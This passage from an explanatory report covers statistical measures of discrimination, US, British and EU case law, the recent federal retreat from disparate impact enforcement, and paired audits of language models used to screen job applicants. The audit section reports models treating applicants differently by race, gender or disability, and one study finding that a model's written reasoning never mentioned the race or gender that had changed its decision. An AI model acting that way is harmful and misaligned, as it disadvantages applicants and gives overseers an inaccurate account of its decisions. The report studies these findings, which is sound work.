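Analysts who use a conditional risk difference assume that women and men with the same recorded attributes are equally qualified, or at least that any remaining difference gives no legitimate reason to treat them differently. This is usually more plausible than assuming that the two groups are equally qualified overall, though it can fail when relevant information is unrecorded.

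### Careless selection

Demographic parity does not restrict how a decision-maker chooses people within each group. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The careless hiring brings in more unqualified people, so the second group later seems to perform worse, and the company may treat this as evidence against that group's members. The chapter compares this to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives.

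Conditioning answers the objection if the records contain the information the careful recruiters used. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group has high test scores. The company hires 300 high-scoring men and no low-scoring men, but picks 300 women at random, about 150 from each half. The overall RD is zero. Among high scorers it is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and among low scorers it is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. These gaps cancel in a signed average, as in the second admissions table.

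If the company instead chose the men by careful interviews that it did not record, the hiring rates might be 30% for both genders at each test score. Conditioning on the score would then not reveal that the company selected men and women differently. Comparing the new employees' performance could reveal this, provided that the company assessed women's and men's work fairly.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

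A conditional risk difference compares averages, so it can miss arbitrary treatment within a subpopulation. If a university admits 30% of the women and 30% of the men with the same major and score, but chooses the men by whether they know a professor, the risk difference is zero. Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness would forbid this because it requires similar people to have similar chances. It would also limit the difference in chances between applicants with scores of 79 and 80, who are never compared when subpopulations are divided by exact score. But it requires deciding who counts as similar, which is again open to dispute.

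Counterfactual fairness, the standard Valério and colleagues use in their audits, requires that a person receive the same decision if their group changed, along with everything that depends on it. Bian and You explain that this differs from comparing two people with identical records, and that it treats every causal effect of group membership as illegitimate.

The invented university in the first admissions table passes the conditional test but fails counterfactual fairness. A woman who applied to computer science had a 32% chance of admission. If she had been a man, she might have applied to electrical engineering and had a 52% chance. The conditional risk difference is suited to checking whether admissions officers treated comparable applicants differently. Counterfactual fairness is more suitable for someone who thinks the university should also offset the influence of gender on the choice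 of major.

### How far the measures disagree in practice

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives both measures for 21 combinations of model and dataset. For equalised odds, it uses the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. These four examples are from before any correction:

| Prediction | Gap in positive rates | Larger error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 0.329 | 0.543 |
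| Maths results at school, by sex | 0.212 | 0.204 |
| Use of health care, by race | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| Default on farm loans, by type of business | 0.009 | 0.073 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the paper's convention, the two measures produce the same result for all 21 combinations. With a threshold of 0.05, the results differ for three, including the last two in the table. The measures therefore identify the same models as having large disparities, but often differ on the size of the disparity. The farm loan model shows how overall rates can hide a serious gap. Only about 5% of borrowers default, so a seven-point gap in detecting defaulters adds less than half a point to the overall gap.

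Small groups make the comparison less reliable. One COMPAS model had an error-rate gap of 1.000, the maximum, but excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data reduced it to 0.296. Error rates are especially unreliable for small groups because the analyst has to divide each group again by true outcome.

Selection rates are sometimes enough to show that error rates differ. In the Adult census data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. If a model is better than chance and satisfies equalised odds, its ratio of selection rates must be at least 0.36. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.078 for a model on this dataset, so the model's error rates must differ between women and men. The RD would not have shown this, because it was about 0.17 and equalised odds allows an RD of up to 0.20, the difference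 in base rates.

Overall and conditional rates can also lead to different conclusions about real hiring systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined recommendations by pymetrics, whose software screens applicants for many employers. Overall, it recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants. The RD of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold, and the ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule. But overall rates could be equal even if software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, so the study argues for analysing each position separately. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that "it is important to always disaggregate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that bias affected over 25% of Black applicants.

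### Matching measures to situations

| Situation | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of human decisions with relevant attributes but no later outcomes | Conditional risk difference | The records may omit legitimate reasons for a decision |
| Reliable outcomes for everyone, as when testing a model on past cases | Equalised odds, or equal opportunity if the main concern is qualified people who lose out | Equalising error rates may require different cut-offs for the groups |
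| Outcomes only for accepted people | Conditional risk difference, with the share of accepted people who proved qualified | Error rates remain unknown |
| Recorded outcomes that may reflect earlier discrimination | Overall and conditional risk differences, ideally with an audit study | The recorded attributes may be biased too |
| Groups that are equally qualified or have an equal claim to the benefit | Demographic parity, with a check on how people were chosen within each group | Careless selection can satisfy it |
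| Two decision-makers who judged the same applicants, with no agreed truth | Difference between their risk differences | It does not show who is biased |
| Suspected arbitrary treatment of individuals | Individual fairness | Someone has to define similarity |
| Attributes that themselves depend on group membership in unacceptable ways | Counterfactual fairness | It requires a causal model and treats all effects of group membership as unacceptable |

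## What a risk difference proves in law

In law, disparate treatment depends on why someone made a decision, and a gap in acceptance rates is only evidence of the reason. "Measure of disparate treatment" is therefore not quite the right name for the risk difference. A conditional risk difference can be good evidence of disparate treatment. A raw one is closer to what a claimant needs to show in a disparate impact case, where the unequal effect is itself part of the wrong.

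### What an American claimant must show

Since 1991, a claimant alleging disparate treatment under Title VII has had to show only that her race, sex or other protected trait was one motivating factor in the employer's decision. An employer who would have made the same decision anyway can avoid paying damages. The claimant doesn't have to prove hostility. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, even though the company said it wanted to protect unborn children.

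Few employers have such explicit rules. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a rejected applicant can instead show that she was qualified and that the employer turned her down and kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason, which she can try to expose as a pretext. A gap in hiring rates may help her do so, but it seldom decides the case, because it doesn't show why the employer rejected her in particular.

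Disparate impact claims follow a different sequence. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, sets out the steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
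3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded many Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

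The gap is central to the first step but doesn't satisfy it alone. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the claimants pointed out that a salmon company's cannery workers were mostly non-white and its other staff mostly white. The Supreme Court required them to identify the practice that caused the disparity. Title VII makes an exception when the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, which could help someone challenging an opaque model.

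Disparate impact and disparate treatment claims require different risk differences. Suppose a warehouse gives a lifting test to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 80% of the men and 50% of the women pass. The warehouse hires half of the passers of each sex, so it hires 40% of the men and 25% of the women. Women who challenge the test would cite the raw RD of 0.15. Women who claim that the warehouse prefers men would need to show a gap in hiring rates among people who passed, and there is none. If an analyst held the test result fixed in the first case, the RD would be zero and the claim would fail before the employer had to justify the test.

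A favourable overall figure does not defeat an impact claim either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.25 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | −0.09 |

The agency argued that Black candidates had done better overall. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting some Black employees does not make up for excluding others with an unjustified test.

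### Statistics as evidence of intent

In disparate treatment law, statistics matter most in pattern-or-practice cases, which allege that an employer discriminates routinely. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a national trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best jobs, which were driving long-distance routes. In 1971, 8 of the company's 314 Black employees drove these routes (2.5%), compared with 1,815 of the 5,901 employees who were neither Black nor Hispanic (31%). The RD was 0.28. The company had hired all eight Black long-distance drivers after the litigation began.

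This comparison was crude because the 5,901 included people who had never wanted to drive a truck. But no refinement could have explained the near-absence of Black drivers, and the government, which also presented more than 40 individual instances of discrimination, won. The U.S. Supreme Court later summarised the standard as requiring the government to prove that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure". The employer then has to justify its decisions about individual applicants.

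A month later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* showed how much depends on the comparison. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the St. Louis area, but only 1.4% and 1.8% of those in this suburban district in two successive school years. An appeal court found this gap enough to establish an initial case of discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the local labour market, but wanted the district to have a chance to rebut the figures with data on its hiring after Title VII began to apply to public employers in 1972.

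The district had hired 405 teachers in the two years, 15 of them Black. It also objected to including the city of St. Louis, which was trying to maintain a half-Black teaching staff and might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The formula from *Castaneda* gives these results:

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
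|---|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

Chance is a plausible explanation only if the city is excluded. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which market was appropriate. Neither comparison is a risk difference, because both use the pool of teachers instead of actual applicants. Records of who applied would have allowed a direct comparison of hiring rates.

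A conditional gap is stronger evidence of disparate treatment than a raw gap because it rules out some innocent explanations, but courts do not require the analyst to rule out all of them. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of an agricultural advisory service compared their pay with that of white colleagues who had similar education, experience and job titles. The lower court refused to consider the analysis because it omitted some influences on pay. The Supreme Court held that omissions normally affect how much weight an analysis deserves, not whether a court may consider it. Claimants have to show that discrimination is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than proving causation with a complete causal graph.

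Even a careful conditional comparison may not establish intent in a particular case. *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) concerned a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. Researchers had studied over 2,000 murder cases and found that, after allowing for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The court wrote "4.3 times as likely", a common misreading of an odds ratio. The court assumed the study was valid but held, by five to four, that the study did not show that anyone in McCleskey's case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

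The court distinguished employment cases, which involve fewer factors and an employer who can explain its decisions. But a similar difficulty arises when an employer has many decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue together over pay and promotion decisions that the company mostly left to local managers. The Supreme Court objected that a regional pay gap might come from only a few stores. A pooled risk difference has the same limitation, since one biased manager or hundreds could produce it.

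### Comparators in Britain and the EU

British law on direct discrimination uses a comparison much like a conditional risk difference. Under the Equality Act 2010, as under the 1975 Act, the circumstances of the people compared must not differ materially, but the comparator can be hypothetical. A woman can therefore win even if no similar man applied, even though an analyst could not calculate a risk difference in that case.

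The choice of "circumstances" raises the same problem as the choice of explanatory attributes. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Peter James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. If we hold pension status fixed, the risk difference between men and women is zero, because every pensioner swam free and everyone else paid. The House of Lords nevertheless found direct discrimination because pension status depended on sex, and it held that the council's wish to help pensioners was no defence.

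The EU's Court of Justice considered a geographic case in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres high in a mostly Roma district, but under two metres high elsewhere. It treated everyone in the district alike, including the complainant, who was not Roma. The court held that this could still be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the policy for reasons connected with ethnic origin. A risk difference of zero within the district would therefore not rule out discrimination by the company, just as it would not for the redlining bank.

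In European discrimination law, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the respondent, who has to disprove it. But in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a difference in treatment and a difference in sex are not enough on their own to shift the burden. A pattern in the employer's decisions may supply the further evidence needed. In *West Midlands Passenger Transport Executive v Singh* (1988), the same court ordered a transport operator to disclose the ethnic origins of applicants for comparable posts because this information could support an individual's claim. The EU court was more cautious in *Meister* (2012). It held that a rejected applicant had no right to information about the successful candidate, but that courts could take an employer's refusal to provide it into account.

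A claimant alleging indirect discrimination has to show that a rule puts her group at a "particular disadvantage" and that she suffers it too. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), officials had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the disparity, so the gap itself established most of what they had to prove. The employer could still show that a candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up, or justify the test as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

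Courts in both systems have avoided settling on a single metric, as the earlier cases on thresholds showed. The phrase "particular disadvantage" also allows claims without statistics. For example, a Sikh man who challenges a ban on headwear doesn't need acceptance rates to show whom it affects.

### Gaps against either group

For race and sex, the absolute value of the risk difference fits American law on disparate treatment well. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed two white workers to sue after their employer dismissed them for theft but kept a Black colleague accused of the same offence. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Ames v. Ohio Dep't of Youth Servs*, five federal appeal courts later made such claims harder by requiring claimants from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that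 discriminates against the majority.

Marlean Ames, who said she lost a promotion and then her position because she was heterosexual, failed this test. SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test on 5 June 2025 and sent her case back. The decision held her to the same standard of proof as anyone else, but did not establish that she had suffered discrimination. Analysts can no longer justify ignoring a gap against men or white applicants by saying that courts would demand additional evidence.

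The law is less clear on whether majority groups can bring disparate impact claims. The US Commission on Civil Rights wrote in 1981 that the doctrine could not sensibly apply to white men. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a one-sided rule would itself be an unconstitutional racial classification. It acknowledges that *Ames* concerned only disparate treatment, but thinks the same reasoning applies to disparate impact. The statute's wording supports this view, since it refers to an impact based on race or sex without naming the groups it protects.

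Symmetry also limits how an employer may respond to a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because it feared a disparate impact claim. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates had passed, an RD of 0.27 and a ratio of 0.54. The Supreme Court held by five to four that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a claim. The large gap alone did not meet this standard, because the exams were job related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative.

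On other grounds, protection runs partly or wholly in one direction:

| Characteristic | US federal employment law | British law |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | Both directions | Both directions, with exceptions such as special treatment for pregnancy |
| Age | Protects people aged 40 and over, and only against preference for the younger | Both directions, but an employer can justify the treatment |
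| Disability | People without a disability can't claim that its absence disadvantaged them | Non-disabled people can't complain merely that disabled people received better treatment |

A British employer may guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet its minimum requirements. If it interviews all of them and 40% of comparable non-disabled applicants, the RD is −0.60. A two-sided test would indicate severe reverse discrimination, although the practice is not discrimination in law. A one-sided test fits disability law better, but it is still inadequate because an employer may have to make adjustments for a disabled person instead of treating everyone alike.

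### Room for positive action

European law also permits some preferences on grounds, such as sex, where it otherwise protects both groups equally. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in departments where they were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that made exceptions when reasons specific to a male candidate justified choosing him. The second rule could still produce a very large gap in favour of women among equally qualified candidates.

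Britain's Equality Act lets an employer use a protected characteristic to choose between equally qualified candidates if this is a proportionate way to address disadvantage or low participation. The employer can't adopt a general policy of preferring people with that characteristic. In 2019 a tribunal upheld a discrimination claim by a white heterosexual man whom Cheshire Police had rejected. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equal and then applied positive action. This mistake resembles conditioning on subpopulations that are too coarse, because candidates who pass the same interview may still differ considerably in merit.

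American law leaves less room for affirmative action. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed limited voluntary plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. The law firm Husch Blackwell's briefing *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its guidance on such plans on 30 June 2026. The two decisions remain binding unless the Supreme Court overrules them, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases may have undermined them.

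### The retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, the branch of American law in which gaps matter most. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and review those already under way, and directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws.

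In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Private claimants could not enforce those rules after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the change mainly ended the department's own enforcement. The department still expects recipients to have racial and ethnic data available, and says outcome data may help prove intentional discrimination.

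Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, as reported in Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, and in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC voted on 28 October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The description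 fits the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 gives the fullest legal argument for the retreat. It starts from the dilemma in *Ricci*. An employer that risks liability for a gap alone has a reason to choose people by race to avoid one, and the government may not pressure employers to do so. The opinion therefore reads Title VII as banning only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Tests and background checks would count as job related unless they had no plausible connection with the job, and claimants would have to prove both the cause of the gap and the existence of an equally effective alternative. The opinion cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) in support, where the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

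On this reading, disparate impact would become a way to detect disparate treatment, and a conditional risk difference would be more useful to claimants than a raw one. But the reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. According to the opinion, there was at least a serious risk of such intent. The reading also stretches the statute, since "consistent with business necessity" is a strange way to describe a practice that is merely convenient or helpful.

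Former EEOC leaders add that since 1964 the statute has banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, according to Husch Blackwell's summary of their reply. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* disputes the premise that employers are liable for gaps alone, because the law prohibits only unjustified practices. This is right about final liability, but an employer may still change its decisions to avoid defending a case.

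The opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it leaves private and state-law claims in place. Employers now have conflicting incentives, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes their uncertainty about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unequal effects. In lending, a civil rights group has sued to overturn the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rollback of protections against discrimination, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

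An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, but it doesn't prescribe a statistic. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prescribes a ratio of selection rates. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year and publish selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but the law sets no pass mark. If a tool selects 50% of white men, the group with the highest rate, and 30% of Black women, the published ratio for Black women is 0.60, and a reader can subtract the rates to get a risk difference of 0.20. The law does not require auditors to compare people with similar qualifications, so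 the figures are better suited to starting a disparate impact inquiry than to proving disparate treatment.

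## Measuring trained classifiers and language models

An auditor of human loan officers can study only the decisions the officers have already made. If a model makes the decisions, the auditor can run it on new applicants, or rerun it on the same applicant with one detail changed. The auditor may also know everything the model receives as input, in which case an essay or interview missing from the auditor's data cannot explain a gap between groups.

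If a model doesn't receive applicants' gender and always gives the same output for the same inputs, women and men with identical inputs get identical predictions. The conditional risk difference is then zero in every subpopulation that holds all the inputs fixed, even if the model uses a proxy for gender such as postcode. To detect the proxy's effect, the auditor has to hold only explanatory attributes fixed, or compare the groups' overall rates.

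### Gaps that come from a model's errors

One way to build a fair model is to remove the gap from past decisions and then train on the repaired records. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues show why this can fail. They define discrimination as the difference between the rate of positive decisions if everyone belonged to the unprotected group and the rate if everyone belonged to the protected group. As with the path method, this causal measure equals the ordinary RD for the whole population if every effect of group membership counts as discrimination and nothing in the causal graph causes membership. The proof also assumes that the graph has no loops, its hidden factors are independent and the decision causes nothing else in it.

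If nothing causes group membership, the members of a group differ systematically from other people only in ways that membership produced. Their acceptance rate is therefore the rate everyone would have if they belonged to that group. The measure counts every effect of membership, so it is much broader than disparate treatment. It would count the whole ten-point gap in the first admissions table, even though that gap came from the choice of major.

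A model's RD on its training data has two parts:

RD of predictions = RD of recorded decisions + ε

ε = (FP₀ − FN₀) − (FP₁ − FN₁)

Zhang and colleagues call ε the error bias. FP is the share of a whole group that the model wrongly accepts, and FN is the share it wrongly refuses. The unprotected group is labeled 0 and the protected group 1. Suppose the repaired records show a 40% acceptance rate for both groups. The model wrongly accepts 7% of unprotected applicants and wrongly refuses 2%, but it wrongly accepts only 2% of protected applicants and wrongly refuses 7%. The error rate is 9% in both groups, yet the model accepts 45% of unprotected applicants and 35% of protected ones. The RD is therefore 0.10, although the training data had no gap.

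The condition for a non-discriminatory model is therefore

|RD of recorded decisions + ε| ≤ τ

The sum has to be small, so repairing the dataset or balancing the model's errors is not enough alone. If the condition holds, the absolute RD in the wider population is at most τ + t with probability at least 1 − δ. For a learning method that chooses among K possible classifiers, δ = 4K² × e^(−n₀n₁t²/n), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes and n is their total. With equal groups, 1,000 possible classifiers and a margin t of 0.05, a 95% guarantee requires about 29,000 records. Most learning methods choose among far more classifiers, so they need more records. Testing the finished model on fresh records requires only about 7,000, because K is then 1.

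Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial populations modelled on the Adult data, with an RD of 0.13. Repairing the recorded decisions reduced the average RD in the training data to at most 0.004, but a decision tree trained on these data still had an average RD of 0.061 to 0.068 in the population. Balancing the tree's errors reduced this to between 0.013 and 0.016. A different repair method, which alters people's other attributes instead of the decisions, left an RD of 0.092 to 0.107 even after the errors were balanced. The guarantee doesn't apply to this method because the model is trained on altered attributes but used on real people whose attributes are unaltered.

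### An audit with DiscriLens

DiscriLens, an interactive program by Wang and colleagues, finds and displays subpopulations with large gaps in a model's predictions. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates which attributes directly cause the decision. The user removes proxies and can change the list of explanatory attributes.
2. It searches for rules that link combinations of attribute values to a positive prediction.
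3. It keeps each combination that includes all the explanatory attributes and no proxies, if the absolute gap between the groups exceeds τ.

A combination may also include attributes that are neither explanatory nor proxies, so the program can find a gap within part of a subpopulation. In the program's display, more saturated colours mark larger absolute gaps, and the hue shows which group does worse. A scatter plot shows how many people are in each subpopulation, so users can distinguish a large gap affecting a few people from a smaller one affecting many.

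In one case, a professor who had taught for more than ten years used DiscriLens to examine predictions of whether students would score above 69 on a test. Female students were the protected group and τ was 0.25. He accepted four explanatory attributes that the program suggested: views of course announcements, raised hands, days absent and the parent responsible for the student. Female and male students had different proportions of high scores in the training data, but no subpopulation had a gap above τ. When he removed the last two attributes, some subpopulations had gaps above τ.

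He then examined the predictions for new students from the most accurate of six models, an XGBoost model. Several subpopulations now had gaps above τ, mostly against male students, and all of them consisted of students absent for more than seven days. The model predicted high scores for almost everyone with fewer absences, which left little room for a gap between the sexes.

The case shows why an auditor should check predictions as well as training data, but it doesn't establish that the model created the gaps. The comparison switched to new students and also replaced actual scores with predictions. Comparing the new students' predictions with their own scores would separate the effects of these two changes. Some gaps may also be due to chance, since the search doesn't test for significance. When another expert repeated the analysis on the much larger Adult dataset, discrimination did not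 increase on new data.

### Paired audits of language models

Language models read applications as text, so a name can reveal an applicant's group even if nobody states it. In a paired audit, the auditor puts a typically white name on one copy of a résumé and a typically Black name on the other, then asks the model to judge each copy separately. Some audits state the group instead of using names. The copies are otherwise identical, so the auditor needs no causal graph to choose comparable people, and the RD directly measures how differently the model treats the two names or labels. Audit studies of employers can't use résumés this similar, because a recruiter would notice.

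Only pairs with different decisions affect the result:

RD = (b − c) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which the model accepts only the unprotected applicant, and c is the number in which it accepts only the protected one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 Black–white pairs and real job postings. For GPT-3.5, b was 953 and c was 443, so the RD was 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. The interval would have been about 1.7 times as wide for two unrelated groups of the same size.

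These are the results for seven of the models, in percentage points, with Black applicants and women as the protected groups:

| Model | Released | RD by race | RD by gender | Black–white pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
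| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | 0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 was the only model with a significant gap against Black applicants or women. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants even after a Bonferroni correction, and the other six showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

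With τ at 0.05, every result in the study would pass except Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favour of women. In ordinary records, a threshold allows for unrecorded differences between applicants. A paired audit has no such differences, so a two-point gap that chance can't explain is evidence of unequal treatment, though it may be too small to matter.

### Gaps in both directions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found gaps in favour of Black and female applicants, but much larger ones. They built on a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues, who largely removed bias in short, invented decision scenarios by instructing the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks gave similar instructions with real résumés whose names they had changed, and the racial gaps for four open models were at first below two percentage points.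 They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

Asking these last three models to reason before answering removed the gap. A gap returned when Karvonen and Marks also added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which changing the applicant's race or gender had changed the decision, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

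An RD that combines several groups can hide a penalty against one of them. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They gave each résumé one random name instead of scoring two copies with different names, so qualifications were equal only on average. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% would pass. Compared with similar white men, the pass rate would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. With equal numbers in the four groups, the RD between white and Black applicants would be about half a percentage point, even though Black women had the highest pass rate and Black men the lowest.

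VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the research team's summary of the published study, reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, the opposite of An and colleagues' result for the same family of models. The two studies used different résumés, and one asked for a yes or no while the other asked for a score, so an audit's result may not hold when the same model is used in another way. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job advertisement also triggered gender and racial bias in six open models.

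Many newer models favour women and Black applicants, and post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, may explain why. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found slight advantages for women and non-white candidates and suggested post-training as the cause. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this explanation by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled.

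Across 29 models and 177 occupations, with the group stated in the application, the trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. These percentages are relative, so if a model selected 40% of men, a 13% higher rate for women would mean selecting about 45% of them, an RD of −0.05.

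*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports discrimination in the more familiar direction, especially against Black men, in simulated résumé screening. The University of Washington, where Wilson and Caliskan did the research, says three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. These figures measure how often a group was favoured, not by how much, so they can't be converted into risk differences. In a later experiment at the university, 528 people showed little bias when choosing job candidates on their own but copied the bias in a simulated AI's recommendations.

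A third copy without a name can show whether one group gains or the other loses. *Fairness Is Not Enough* used such controls and found that one version of Gemini penalised only Black men in a human-resources setting, though this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

### Audits that found no clear gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, and its interval included zero. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check their method, which reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest.

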